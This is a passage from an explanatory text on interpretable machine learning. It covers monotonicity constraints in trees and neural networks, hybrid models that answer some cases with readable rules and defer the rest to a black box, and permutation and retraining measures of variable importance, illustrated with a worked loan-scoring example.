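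This check alone doesn't make the tree increasing, because later splits on other inputs can reverse the order. The algorithm might split both groups by income, giving the poorer half 0.5 in the left group and 0.45 in the right. A poorer applicant's score would then fall from 0.5 to 0.45 when their utilisation rose past the threshold.

To prevent this, the algorithm takes the midpoint of the original leaf values, (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. From then on, no leaf on the left may exceed 0.4 and no leaf on the right may fall below it. The algorithm lowers the left leaf from 0.5 to 0.4 and keeps the right leaf at 0.45. Every later leaf on the left is therefore at or below every later leaf on the right, whatever other inputs the tree uses.

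The midpoint is a stricter bound than necessary. If the right group had stayed at 0.6, a left leaf of 0.5 would not have violated the constraint. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) therefore uses the other side's actual value as the bound, so the left leaf can go up to 0.6. This requires more bookkeeping, because after each new split the algorithm has to climb the tree to every constrained split above it, go down the opposite branch, and update the bounds there.

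Auguste and colleagues propose a fast version, which keeps one lower and one upper bound for each leaf, and a slower one, which also tracks which part of the leaf each bound applies to. In their worked example, a group whose true value is 0.7 gets a prediction of 0.45 under the midpoint rule, 0.5 under the fast version and 0.7 under the slow one. They also predicted which people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000, with constraints on age, years of education and weekly hours. Compared with the midpoint rule, their best method reduced the loss by up to 1 per cent early in training and by about 0.1 per cent at its best point. The gain is probably small mainly because, in boosting, later trees can make up for the limits placed on an earlier one.

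Their best method also discourages constrained splits near the top of a tree. A greedy algorithm overrates those splits because it counts the immediate reduction in error but not the restrictions they place on all the leaves below.

### How neural networks enforce it

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's rate of change with respect to one input is the slope of the activation times the weight on that input. Since the usual activations never slope downwards, the neuron's output never falls when an input with a non-negative weight rises. If all the weights in a network of such neurons are non-negative, the network's output never falls when any input rises.

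One way to keep the weights positive is to let the algorithm learn an unrestricted number w and use eʷ as the weight, as Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues do in *MonoNet* (2023). The added constants can have any sign. A network with non-negative weights can even calculate the loan formula exactly:

f(u, m) = 0.1 + 0.2 ReLU(u) + 0.6 ReLU(u + m − 1)

If the applicant has not missed a payment, the last neuron receives u − 1, which is never positive, so it outputs zero. If the applicant has missed one, the neuron receives u and outputs u. For applicant B the sum is 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.58, as before.

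But a network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations can produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as one moves along a straight line. This is because ReLU is convex, adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and applying ReLU to a convex function keeps it convex. Such a network can't learn an effect that levels off. Suppose the risk is 0.1 with no missed payments, 0.4 with one and 0.5 with two. A convex function that is right at zero and two can be at most 0.3 at one, the average of 0.1 and 0.5, so no amount of training will make the network fit all three values.

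Mixing in activations that level off fixes this. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) credits the fix to Runje and Shankaranarayana. For k missed payments, the function min(k, 1) rises to 1 and then stays flat. The sum 0.1 + 0.1k + 0.2 min(k, 1) equals 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for k = 0, 1 and 2, and it never decreases as k grows.

A lattice instead stores the score at each corner of a grid and interpolates between the corners. With the loan model's corner scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, interpolation reproduces the loan formula. To keep the lattice increasing in utilisation, the algorithm only has to enforce two inequalities, which require each corner at u = 1 to score at least as much as the matching corner at u = 0. Two more inequalities do the same for missed payments. The number of corners doubles with each added input, so deep lattice networks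 chain together many small lattices. Tan notes that companies have used these networks in production ranking systems.

Another design limits how steeply a network's output can fall, then adds a straight line that rises at least as fast. If a Lipschitz bound keeps the output of a network g from changing by more than 0.5 per unit of utilisation u, g + 0.5u can't decrease as u rises. In the loan example, g would be 0.1 − 0.3u + 0.6um, with a slope in u of −0.3 for clean records and 0.3 after a missed payment. Inputs without a required direction get no added line, so the output can rise or fall with them.

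### Building the property in or checking it afterwards

All these methods make the model monotone whatever weights or leaf values training produces. A developer could instead train an ordinary model and check it for violations, but even accurate models can have many. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, tested an unconstrained model that predicts wildfire severity. When a small change in the weather inputs noticeably moved the prediction, the prediction moved opposite to the textbook direction about 48 per cent of the time.

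Penalising monotonicity violations during training makes them rarer. But Tan objects that this doesn't guarantee there are none, and that auditors will have difficulty finding those that remain because whether they occur depends on the input. Testing the model on random applicants can't rule out violations either, though it can find some.

Monotonicity can be checked exactly, but the check can take far too long. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, and credits the result to earlier work on checking rules. A violation is easy to confirm by running two inputs through the network, but showing that there are no violations is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution, which no known method does quickly in every case.

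Wurm's proof turns any such formula into a network. He first builds a network g(z) whose output is always zero if the formula has no solution and reaches 1 at some input z if it has one. He then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and calculates ReLU(g(z) − t). If the formula has no solution, the output is zero everywhere, so it never falls as t rises. If the formula has a solution, the output falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1 at a z where g(z) = 1. The network is therefore non-decreasing in t exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast monotonicity checker could also quickly determine whether such a formula has a solution.

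This result concerns the worst case, and existing solvers can check some networks. But they have to repeat the check after each retraining, whereas a built-in constraint still holds. Wurm also shows that the problem is theoretically even harder for networks with smooth sigmoid activations. He considers it reasonable to use designs that are monotone by construction.

A reader can check a small readable model for monotonicity in a minute, but the model may fail the check. In the rule list that CORELS usually learned from the Broward County records, the prediction never falls as the number of prior offences rises. But the list predicts no new charge for a 20-year-old woman with two prior offences and a new charge for the same woman at 21. Someone who expects risk to fall with age would object to this, and nothing in the training prevented it.

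### What follows from one refusal

Suppose the lender keeps the loan formula secret but guarantees that the score never falls as utilisation rises. The lender has refused B, who has missed a payment and has a utilisation of 0.6. Anyone else with a missed payment and a utilisation of at least 0.6 must score at least as high as B, so the lender must refuse them too. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, and 40 per cent of those have a utilisation of 0.6 or more. An outsider can therefore infer that the lender refuses at least 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of all applicants. With the formula, the outsider could work out that the lender refuses 25 per cent. Without it, they can't tell whether the lender refuses people who have missed a payment and have a utilisation between 0.5 and 0.6.

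Approvals carry over in the other direction. If the guarantee also covers missed payments, and the lender approves somebody with a missed payment and a utilisation of 0.4, it must approve everyone with a utilisation of 0.4 or less, who make up 40 per cent of applicants.

The guarantee also lets an outsider learn much more from each query. An outsider who knows that the lender approves people with a missed payment at u = 0 and refuses them at u = 1 can test the halfway point, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat. Ten queries are enough to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. Without the guarantee, the decision could switch back and forth between any two points the outsider had tried.

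The practical benefit for B is knowing that lower utilisation can't raise the score, but B still doesn't know how much lower utilisation has to be. Even if the lender published all four corner scores, monotonicity would imply only that B's score lay between 0.1 and 0.9. The guarantee also doesn't show whether the inputs interact, since the additive model −0.05 + 0.5u + 0.3m satisfies it.

Inputs without a constraint can affect the prediction in any way. Boosting libraries constrain only numeric inputs, because categories such as occupation or region have no natural order. A lender can therefore truthfully say that its model is monotone in debt even if the model treats applicants from two regions very differently for no good reason.

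The guarantee may also not cover what an applicant does. Suppose B pays off a card from savings, and the model's score increases with utilisation and decreases with savings. Lower utilisation can only help B and lower savings can only hurt, so B can't tell from the guarantee whether the score will rise or fall.

Inputs that the lender calculates from other data also need care. If a model is increasing in "the rise in utilisation since last month", heavy borrowing last month lowers the score. Tan points out that averages, maxima and counts of breaches avoid this problem, because none of them falls when any month's exposure rises. Feeding these summaries into a constrained boosted model makes the score monotone in the raw monthly figures.

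### MonoNet and monotone hidden features

With images or laboratory measurements, developers often can't say whether the output should rise or fall as any given raw input increases. MonoNet applies the constraint to features learned inside the network. Its first layers are unrestricted and produce a small set of these features. From there to the output, all the weights are positive except for scaling factors, which can be positive or negative. The sign of these factors shows whether a feature raises or lowers an output, and this direction is the same for every case.

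Nguyen and colleagues trained a MonoNet to sort immune cells into 20 types from 13 surface markers, using about 81,000 cells. The monotone part begins at a layer of eight neurons. A reader can see, for example, that the fourth neuron raises the score for immature B cells. But this is of little use without knowing what activates that neuron, which is hard to see because the layers below it are unrestricted.

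To find out, Nguyen and colleagues compared the markers of the cells that activated the neuron most and least, calculated Shapley values, and ran an algorithm that infers causal links. The first two procedures ranked the same four markers highest, although in a different order. The third identified three markers, two of which were among those four. Two of the markers that made the neuron active, CD19 and CD38, fit what biologists know about immature B cells. This is encouraging, but the interpretation comes from post-hoc methods that don't fully agree, and the monotonicity guarantee doesn't cover it.

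Nguyen and colleagues say that the model is not fully interpretable with respect to its inputs. They also note that the last layer of an ordinary deep network is already monotone in their sense, so a monotone link from hidden features to outputs is not informative by itself. Its value depends on how readable the features are and how much of the computation happens after them. They offer some evidence that the monotone layers after the readable layer do part of the sorting. When they grouped the cells by their activity in each layer, the groups matched the model's predictions worst at the readable layer and better in the monotone layers.

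MonoNet classified 90.2 per cent of the cells correctly, against 88.9 per cent for a decision tree limited to five levels and 99.6 per cent for an unrestricted tree of 17 levels. On ordinary tabular data it did about as well as small readable models, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that a MonoNet may be unnecessary there. On small medical images, its accuracy fell short of a standard network's by margins ranging from 0.2 percentage points for skin lesions (73.3 against 73.5 per cent) to 14 points for organs (79.5 against 93.5 per cent).

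### What the constraints cost in accuracy

Koklev ran the broadest test of this question for credit models. He trained boosted trees on five public datasets with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, once with constraints and once without. He used the same training and test cases for both versions and chose their settings from the same options. For each input, he chose a direction from economic reasoning and earlier research, checked it against the training data, and left the input unconstrained if the direction was unclear.

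Koklev's main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. He reports each performance loss as a percentage change from the unconstrained model. To estimate the uncertainty, he used a paired bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random resamples of the test cases and comparing the two models on each one.

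| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | AUC loss across libraries | Brier score, average worsening | AUC loss with wrong directions (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.9% | about 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
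| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | about 0 to 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

On the two largest datasets the constraints barely reduced performance. The Polish data were the exception, with a Brier score almost 13 per cent worse with every library and a drop of 14 to 16 per cent in a measure focused on the rare bankruptcies. A lender who only ranks applicants might not worry about an AUC loss of 2 or 3 per cent. But a bank that sets interest rates or capital reserves needs accurate probabilities, so the Brier score is more relevant to it.

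Koklev suggests that constraints reduce predictive performance substantially when there are many of them relative to the number of cases, but his data give this little support. The Polish and German datasets both have between five and six constraints per thousand training cases, yet the average AUC loss was 2.4 per cent in one and 0.3 per cent in the other. The German test set has only 300 cases, and its confidence intervals range from −1.9 to 3.2 per cent, so the comparison is inconclusive.

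Koklev split each dataset into training and test cases only once, so the bootstrap doesn't show how much the loss in predictive performance would change with different training cases. He also constrained only inputs whose direction of effect seemed clear and agreed with the training data. The near-zero losses therefore apply to constraints that a careful analyst has vetted, and a regulator's uniform list might reduce performance more.

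Kriuk raises a more basic problem with such figures. A model that ignores an input is increasing in it, because its output never changes when the input does. It is decreasing in it for the same reason. The worst a constraint can do, then, is make the algorithm throw the input away. If P is the cost of the constraints and Δ is the cost of removing the constrained inputs altogether, then for the best possible models

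0 ≤ P ≤ Δ

If constraints barely lower a model's performance, they may be correct, or the constrained inputs may have added almost nothing because other inputs carried the same information. In Kriuk's wildfire data, a model using only latitude and longitude reached 93 per cent of the full model's performance. The same weather constraints appeared to lower performance about seven times as much once he removed the coordinates. The effect also depended on the size of the test areas. With areas one degree wide, the constraints lowered the performance score by 0.046, and with areas ten degrees wide they seemed to raise it by 0.014, although he estimates that differences below 0.022 are indistinguishable from noise.

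Koklev's main comparison doesn't include Δ, but his wrong-direction test partly makes up for this. He trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that higher income, for instance, could raise the predicted risk but never lower it. Training could still produce a model that didn't use the constrained inputs at all, so the loss in AUC is a rough lower limit on how much those inputs contributed. It was about 10 per cent for Lending Club and 21 per cent for Give Me Some Credit. With the constraints in their intended directions, the loss was 0.2 per cent or less on both datasets. Since the inputs mattered, such small losses are good evidence that the intended directions were right.

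On the Polish data, reversing all 41 directions lowered AUC only 1.6 times as much as using the supposedly correct ones. Koklev concludes that constraining these inputs in any direction substantially lowers AUC. One possible reason is that most of them are financial ratios, which don't always have a consistent meaning. For example, a company with a loss and negative equity has a positive return on equity.

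A constraint sometimes improves predictions by stopping the algorithm from fitting noise. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) trained networks that learn a curve for every connection, using artificial data in which the output rose with every input. With four inputs, the typical squared error was 0.01 for the monotone network and 105 for the ordinary one. The ordinary network had overfitted badly, so a correct constraint shouldn't normally be expected to help this much.

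Tan thinks comparisons with unconstrained models are often unhelpful. If a lender would reject any model that breaks the constraint, the accuracy of such a model is irrelevant, and the useful comparison is between two monotone models. Koklev's figures matter mainly to lenders who haven't yet decided whether to require monotonicity.

### Who chooses the direction

Developers can't make this choice from the data alone, because a constraint is sometimes meant to override a pattern in the data. In the pneumonia model, a developer who required that asthma never lower the predicted risk would have removed the misleading reduction in risk for asthma before anyone saw the graph.

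But the constraint wouldn't have given the model the true effect of asthma. Because asthma is associated with lower risk in the records, the algorithm would probably have set its effect to zero, and an asthmatic patient would have got the same predicted risk as a similar patient without asthma. That is safer than predicting a lower risk, though the prediction may still be too low for a patient who goes untreated. And if the model had an unconstrained input correlated with asthma, such as an inhaler prescription, that input could still have wrongly lowered the predicted risk for asthmatic patients.

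Some effects have no single direction. Suppose the risk of death is 0.3 for patients with low blood pressure, 0.1 for those with normal pressure and 0.3 for those with high pressure, and the three groups are equally large. If a model's predicted risk can't fall as pressure rises, the predictions with the smallest squared error are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The first is too low and the second too high, and more data won't correct them. The developer could replace the input with the distance from normal pressure, since risk increases with that distance, but would then have to decide what counts as normal. Koklev recommends leaving inputs like age unconstrained unless there is good evidence for a direction, and plotting their effects with and without the constraint.

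Wurm writes that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, while Tan calls the strict version, which covers every raw input, his own commitment, not a legal requirement. Either way, someone at the lender has to turn a general expectation into a list of inputs and the direction in which each may move the score. That list is short enough to publish, and an outsider could challenge it without seeing the model.

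### Monotonicity as a form of fairness

People also defend these constraints on ethical grounds, regardless of their effect on accuracy. Wang and Gupta argued in 2020 that learned models easily violate ordinary norms, such as not penalising people for good attributes, and that monotonicity constraints can enforce some of these norms. For instance, a model might lower an applicant's chances because of a better exam result if the few people in the data with a similar combination of results happened to do badly. The applicant would have a legitimate complaint even if the pattern were not due to chance.

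The pairwise constraints have a similar justification. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* argues from forgiveness that an old missed payment shouldn't count more heavily than a recent one, and from fair punishment that a serious offence should count more heavily than a minor one. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* adds an argument from incentives, that customers shouldn't be able to raise their credit score by paying later.

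All these norms compare two people, or two versions of one person, who are identical in every other input, so they don't limit differences between groups. In the Broward County records, black defendants had more past crimes on average than white ones. A model that is increasing in past crimes treats each extra offence consistently but will still tend to give black defendants higher scores. The constraint also doesn't correct for police recording offences more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. It only ensures that the extra recorded offences never lower a defendant's score.

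## Models that explain some predictions and defer the rest

A monotonicity constraint applies to every applicant but gives none of them the full reason for a decision. With a hybrid model, some people get the full reason and the others get none. Each case first goes to a small readable model, such as a rule list or a tree. This model either makes a prediction or defers, which means passing the case to a black box. If g is the readable model and b is the black box, the hybrid's prediction for a case x is

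g(x), if g(x) is a prediction
b(x), if g(x) is "defer"

Because "defer" is one of g's possible outputs, anyone who can read g can also see which cases go to the black box.

When a rule covers a patient, the hybrid gives the rule's answer even if the black box would have answered differently. The rule is therefore the true reason for the prediction, although the prediction may be wrong.

### Coverage and sufficiency

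The lender's published rule, "no missed payment, approve", covers half of all applicants and always matches the secret formula's decisions for them. Suppose the lender adds a second rule, "missed payment and utilisation of at least 0.5, refuse". This rule also always matches the formula, and together the two rules cover 75 per cent of applicants. Applicants A and B now have a reason for their refusals. Only people with a missed payment and a utilisation below 0.5 still depend on the secret formula.

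Both rules are sufficient explanations, because everyone who meets the condition gets the same decision. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with Anchors, a post-hoc method whose rules hold only with high probability, so two applicants can meet the same Anchors rule and get different decisions.

A hybrid can also lose sufficiency if something other than its rules decides which cases go to the black box. Suppose a hidden filter sent some applicants with clean records to the black box, which refused a few of them. "No missed payment" would then no longer explain an approval, because it would not guarantee one.

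### The price of deferring a case

More coverage usually means more mistakes, so the training algorithm needs a rate of exchange. Schwartz and colleagues minimise

(error rate of the hybrid) + λ × (share of cases deferred)

Suppose the black box is wrong for 10 per cent of a group of applicants and the best readable answer is wrong for 12 per cent. Deferring adds 0.10 + λ per person to the loss and answering adds 0.12, so the readable model should answer if λ is above 0.02. So λ is the extra error rate the lender will accept in return for an explanation. Many versions also add a penalty for each rule or leaf, as CORELS does.

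The lender could instead set a maximum share of deferred cases and minimise the error within that limit. This sometimes gives a better model than any value of λ. Schwartz and colleagues construct seven cases for which a tree with only one yes-or-no question has these options, assuming a perfect black box:

| Cases deferred | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 |

Someone who can defer at most three cases should choose the option that defers three and makes two mistakes. Measured in cases, its loss is 2 + 3λ, where λ is the penalty for each deferral. This is lower than the loss of 3 from never deferring only if λ is below 1/3, and lower than the loss of 1 + 4λ from deferring four cases and making one mistake only if λ is above 1. No λ satisfies both conditions, so minimizing the loss never leads to this option. On 13 real datasets, though, setting a limit on deferrals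 improved the average accuracy of converted trees by less than 0.3 percentage points.

A firm limit also makes coverage predictable. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, reran two earlier methods that search for rules by making random changes and encourage coverage with a penalty. On the COMPAS data, someone who wanted one of these methods to cover at least 50 per cent of cases would have had to accept coverage of about 75 per cent in half of the runs. Ferry and colleagues therefore adapted CORELS to accept only rule lists that reach a chosen minimum coverage on the training data.

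They also compare two orders of training. If developers train the black box first, the algorithm can choose rules that correct the black box's mistakes. If they train the rules first, they can give the remaining cases more weight when training the black box, so that it specialises in them. But the algorithm then can't take the black box's mistakes into account when choosing the rules.

### A greedy rule list with a guarantee

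Frost and colleagues build the readable part as a rule list. Their algorithm starts with a pool of candidate rules, a minimum size for each rule and a target coverage. At each step it counts how many of the remaining training cases each rule covers and how many of those it gets wrong. It ignores rules below the minimum size, because a rule that covers only three cases might be right about them by luck. From the rest, it adds the rule with the lowest share of mistakes to the list, removes the cases that rule covers, and repeats. When the list reaches the target coverage, the algorithm ends it with "otherwise, defer".

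A greedy algorithm like this might miss the best list, but Frost and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse its list can be. Suppose there is a list of k rules that covers a share c of the training cases and gets a share b of those wrong. With suitable settings, the algorithm finds a list with

- at most 4k rules,
- coverage of at least c/2, and
- mistakes on at most a share 4b of the cases it covers.

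For instance, if a list of three rules could cover 60 per cent of cases with 5 per cent mistakes, the algorithm would use at most 12 rules to cover at least 30 per cent of cases with at most 20 per cent mistakes.

To see why, set the minimum size to c/(4k) and the target coverage to c/2. Until the algorithm stops, at least half of the cases covered by the ideal list remain. Some of the ideal rules may have too few cases left to meet the minimum size, but there are at most k of these, so together they cover at most c/4 of the remaining cases. The other ideal rules cover at least c/4, which is a quarter of the ideal list's cases. Even if all of the ideal list's mistakes fall in that quarter, the average share of mistakes there is 4b. At least one of these rules is no worse than the average, and the algorithm picks a rule at least as good. Since every chosen rule covers at least c/(4k) of the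 cases, the algorithm reaches its target within 4k rules.

This argument works only if the candidate pool includes combinations of up to k of the original conditions, because the third rule in a list applies only when its own condition holds and the first two do not. The pool grows quickly with k. A fourfold increase in mistakes would also be unacceptable in most hospitals, so the practical case for the algorithm depends more on how it performs on real data.

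Frost and colleagues illustrate this approach with mammograms. One of their three rules predicts "benign" for a round shape with a circumscribed (well-defined) margin, and another predicts "benign" for an oval shape unless the margin is ill-defined. The three rules cover 63 per cent of the test cases, and a neural network handles the rest. The hybrid is right 79 per cent of the time, less than one percentage point below the network alone. In their main experiment, a list of 15 rules covered 95 per cent of the mammograms, with an accuracy of 79.1 per cent against 79.6 for the network. A doctor using the longer list could explain many more of the predictions but would have to learn five times as many rules.

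Across 13 datasets, the lists covered 69 per cent of cases on average, and the hybrids were about 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the black boxes. The loss was small partly because Frost and colleagues lengthened each list only while its validation error stayed within half a point of the black box's. Coverage is therefore the more informative result. It was 12 per cent for heart disease and 99.9 per cent for reoffending, where the hybrid was almost an ordinary rule list.

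Low coverage doesn't prove that the deferred cases are difficult. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the list had one rule and covered 27 per cent of cases. But when Frost and colleagues tried a decision tree on the same data, it classified every mushroom correctly with 15 leaves.

In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) call coverage "transparency" and plot accuracy against it. When they predicted income from census data, accuracy barely fell until the readable part handled half the cases. When they predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon or whether police would frisk someone, accuracy fell steadily as coverage rose.

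A hybrid could be more accurate than its black box, since simple rules are less likely to fit noise. Ferry and colleagues derive an error bound that is tightest at an intermediate level of coverage, but they warn that it is too loose to show which level is best in practice. On Wang and Lin's juvenile delinquency data, two rules covered 80 per cent of cases and accuracy rose from 90.4 to 90.6 per cent, a difference of roughly two people among about 800 test cases.

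### Trees with leaves that defer

Schwartz and colleagues use decision trees in which each leaf either gives an answer or defers. They compare three ways to build one.

CART-and-convert grows an ordinary CART tree without using the black box. It then changes a leaf to "defer" wherever the black box's error rate plus λ is lower than the leaf's own error rate. Suppose a loan tree splits only on missed payments, and we count the formula's decisions as correct. The leaf for clean records has an error rate of 0, and the other leaf has an error rate of 0.5 whether it approves or denies. For any λ below 0.5, the algorithm keeps "approve" for clean records and defers everyone else.

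PI-CART takes the black box into account as it grows the tree, favouring splits that separate regions where the black box is informative from regions where it isn't. PI-Branches searches for the tree with the lowest total of error, a penalty for deferring and a penalty for each leaf. It needs yes-or-no inputs, and it ran out of memory on the two largest of 20 datasets.

Schwartz and colleagues also set aside three artificial puzzles on which greedy algorithms are known to fail. On the remaining 15 datasets, they found each method's best accuracy at every level of coverage and averaged the results. The methods averaged between 84.8 and 85.4 per cent overall. On 10 of the 15 datasets, they were within 1.2 percentage points of each other. The largest gap, about 11 points, was on sonar data with only about 60 test cases. The small datasets didn't consistently favour any method. The similar averages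 are weaker evidence than they look, because on five datasets all the methods had the same score to one decimal place.

Theory also helps explain why conversion does well. Suppose the black box is equally accurate in every region, and let z be its error rate plus λ, the penalty for deferring one case. Let R be the error rate of the best tree that never defers, and suppose CART finds that tree. The converted tree can keep all its answers, for a loss of R, or defer every case, for a loss of z, so its loss need not exceed the smaller of the two.

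A perfect algorithm could choose a different tree, but that tree's error without deferring would be at least R. The majority answer in any leaf is wrong at most half of the time, so the leaf's cost after deferring is at least 2z times its original cost. The perfect algorithm's total cost is therefore at least 2zR when z is below one half. The gap between the two algorithms is largest when z = R, where it is at most R − 2R². This bound is 0.08 when R is 0.1, and it never exceeds 1/8.

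A limit of 12.5 percentage points can't by itself explain average differences of less than one point. The real datasets probably also lack the patterns a more sophisticated algorithm could use. To illustrate such a pattern, Schwartz and colleagues made a dataset in which the black box is always right on half of the cases and guesses on the rest. One input identifies the two halves but carries no information about the correct answer, so splitting on it doesn't help ordinary CART. PI-CART and PI-Branches can use it to defer where the black box is reliable, and both clearly outperformed conversion on this dataset.

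The choice between lists and trees also seems to matter little. Schwartz and colleagues compared their trees with Frost and colleagues' lists at equal coverage, and the two differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on the four largest datasets.

### Recognising birds

Pixels are poor inputs for a readable tree, so Schwartz and colleagues combined their tree with a concept bottleneck model. In such a model, one network converts a photograph into concepts people understand, such as "grey back", and a second stage, often another neural network, predicts the label from those concepts. Schwartz and colleagues replaced the second stage with a tree that applies at most eight tests to 112 concepts and can defer to a network that works directly from the pixels.

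The task was to identify 200 species of bird. The hybrid matched the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model, whose second stage had about 60,000 parameters, with the tree classifying 57 per cent of the photographs. In one example, the tree identifies a green kingfisher. A photograph of a belted kingfisher follows the same path for four questions, but the concept network detects a grey back, which sends the photograph to a leaf that defers.

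Any two photographs that follow the same path get the same answer, so these explanations are sufficient. But a neural network estimates the concepts, and it may detect a grey back on a bird that doesn't have one. The path would then describe the bird wrongly even if the species were right. The 57 per cent also comes from matching another concept bottleneck model, and such models tend to be less accurate than an unrestricted black box.

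### Who gets no explanation

Coverage counts the people a rule list decides, whether it approves or refuses them. Suppose the lender starts with "no missed payment, approve" and wants to reach 75 per cent coverage. It could add the refusal rule from earlier or a second approval rule, "utilisation below 0.5, approve". Both lists would have two rules and the same coverage, and neither would ever disagree with the formula, so neither Frost and colleagues' algorithm nor the penalty λ gives a reason to prefer one. With the refusal rule, the formula approves everyone left to it. With the second approval rule, it refuses everyone left to it, so no refused applicant gets an explanation.

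B might still prefer the list that doesn't cover B's case. If the lender publishes "utilisation below 0.5, approve", B knows that cutting utilisation from 0.6 to 0.49 will secure the loan. The refusal rule explains B's refusal, but at 0.49 the secret formula would decide B's application, and B couldn't be sure of the result.

The same imbalance appears in Wang and Lin's census model. Its two readable rules cover 71.6 per cent of people, and both predict an income below $50,000. Every prediction of a higher income comes from the black box. Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. If people with high predicted incomes were given loans, every approval would be unexplained, but if they were selected for tax audits, nobody selected would get a reason.

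Frost and colleagues describe their approach as dividing the population into an easier part and a harder part, where accuracy requires giving up an explanation. People with unusual circumstances may be more likely to fall into the harder part, and may also have the best grounds for challenging a decision. The defence is that a well-trained hybrid defers people when the black box is sufficiently more accurate for their group, so they lose an explanation but have a better chance of a correct decision. Both Frost and colleagues and Schwartz and colleagues measure how many cases their models cover, but not whether the people left out differ in their need for an explanation, so their results don't settle the objection.

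One remedy is to write rules only for unfavourable decisions. Frost and colleagues' algorithm allows this with the same guarantee. In the loan example, the refusal rule alone covers 25 per cent of applicants but explains every refusal. The explanations also become shorter. If every rule leads to refusal, any rule a person meets is a sufficient reason, whereas in a mixed list someone who meets the tenth rule also has to know that the first nine didn't apply. On real data, however, the black box may still refuse people whom no rule covers.

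Frost and colleagues concede that hybrids may be inappropriate where regulators require explanations for everyone. Wang and Lin suggest applying a post-hoc explainer to the deferred cases. The people in those cases would then also get an explanation, but it would not be guaranteed to give the actual reason for the decision.

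## Variable importance measures

People who can't read a model often settle for a ranking of its inputs. A variable importance measure gives each input a number for how much it matters, but an input can matter in different ways. An auditor may ask how much a bank's current model depends on missed payments. An analyst deciding whether to keep buying payment records needs to know how much accuracy any model would lose without them. Applicant A wants to know how much the missed payment contributed to a score of 0.9. These questions have different answers, even for the loan formula.

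### Shuffling one input

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The procedure works for any model, and nobody has to look inside it:

1. Measure the model's average error on a set of cases.
2. Shuffle one column of the data, so that each case gets its value of that input from a randomly chosen case.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled data and measure the error again.
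4. Subtract the first error from the second.

In symbols, the importance of input j is

(1/n) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

where L is the loss for one case and xᵢ′ is case i with the shuffled value of input j. Instead of relying on one random shuffle, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, average over every possible swap between two cases. They also divide the errors instead of subtracting them, and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the error.

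Suppose the loan model's formula is calibrated, so that applicants with any given u and m default at exactly the rate it predicts. With squared error, the increase in loss then equals the average squared change in the score. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove this for a model that predicts perfectly in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. It also holds for a calibrated model, because the random part of each outcome is unrelated to the shuffle.

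Shuffling utilisation changes a score by the slope, 0.2 or 0.8, times the difference between two random utilisations. The average squared slope is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34 and the average squared difference is 1/6, so the importance of utilisation is 0.34/6 = 0.057. Shuffling missed payments changes m for half of the applicants and moves each of their scores by 0.6u. The average of u² is 1/3, so the importance of missed payments is 0.36 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.060. The formula's squared error before shuffling is 0.177, so the two ratios are 1.32 and 1.34.

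### Training again without the input

Another approach is to delete the column, train a new model on the remaining inputs, and compare errors:

importance of j = error of the model trained without j − error of the model trained on everything

Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Fisher and colleagues point out that it compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one relies on the input. They call it algorithm reliance because the same training algorithm produces both models.

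Without payment records, the best possible loan model is 0.1 + 0.5u. Without utilisation, the best possible model predicts 0.2 for people with clean records and 0.5 for everyone else. One can also measure how much each input alone reduces the error, compared with predicting the average of 0.35 for everyone.

| Measure (squared error) | Utilisation | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the input, keep the model | 0.0567 | 0.0600 |
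| Remove the input, train again | 0.0283 | 0.0300 |
| Use the input alone | 0.0208 | 0.0225 |

Retraining without the input gives exactly half the permutation figures. After a shuffle, the formula still uses the input, but with a value taken from another case. A retrained model uses the input's average effect instead, and an average adds half as much expected squared error as a random draw.

Using both inputs reduces the error by 0.0508, but the reductions from using each alone add up to only 0.0433. The other 0.0075 comes from their interaction, which requires both inputs. The retraining figures add up to 0.0583 because removing either input also removes the whole interaction, so the sum counts it twice. Someone who saw only one row of the table couldn't tell that the inputs interact.

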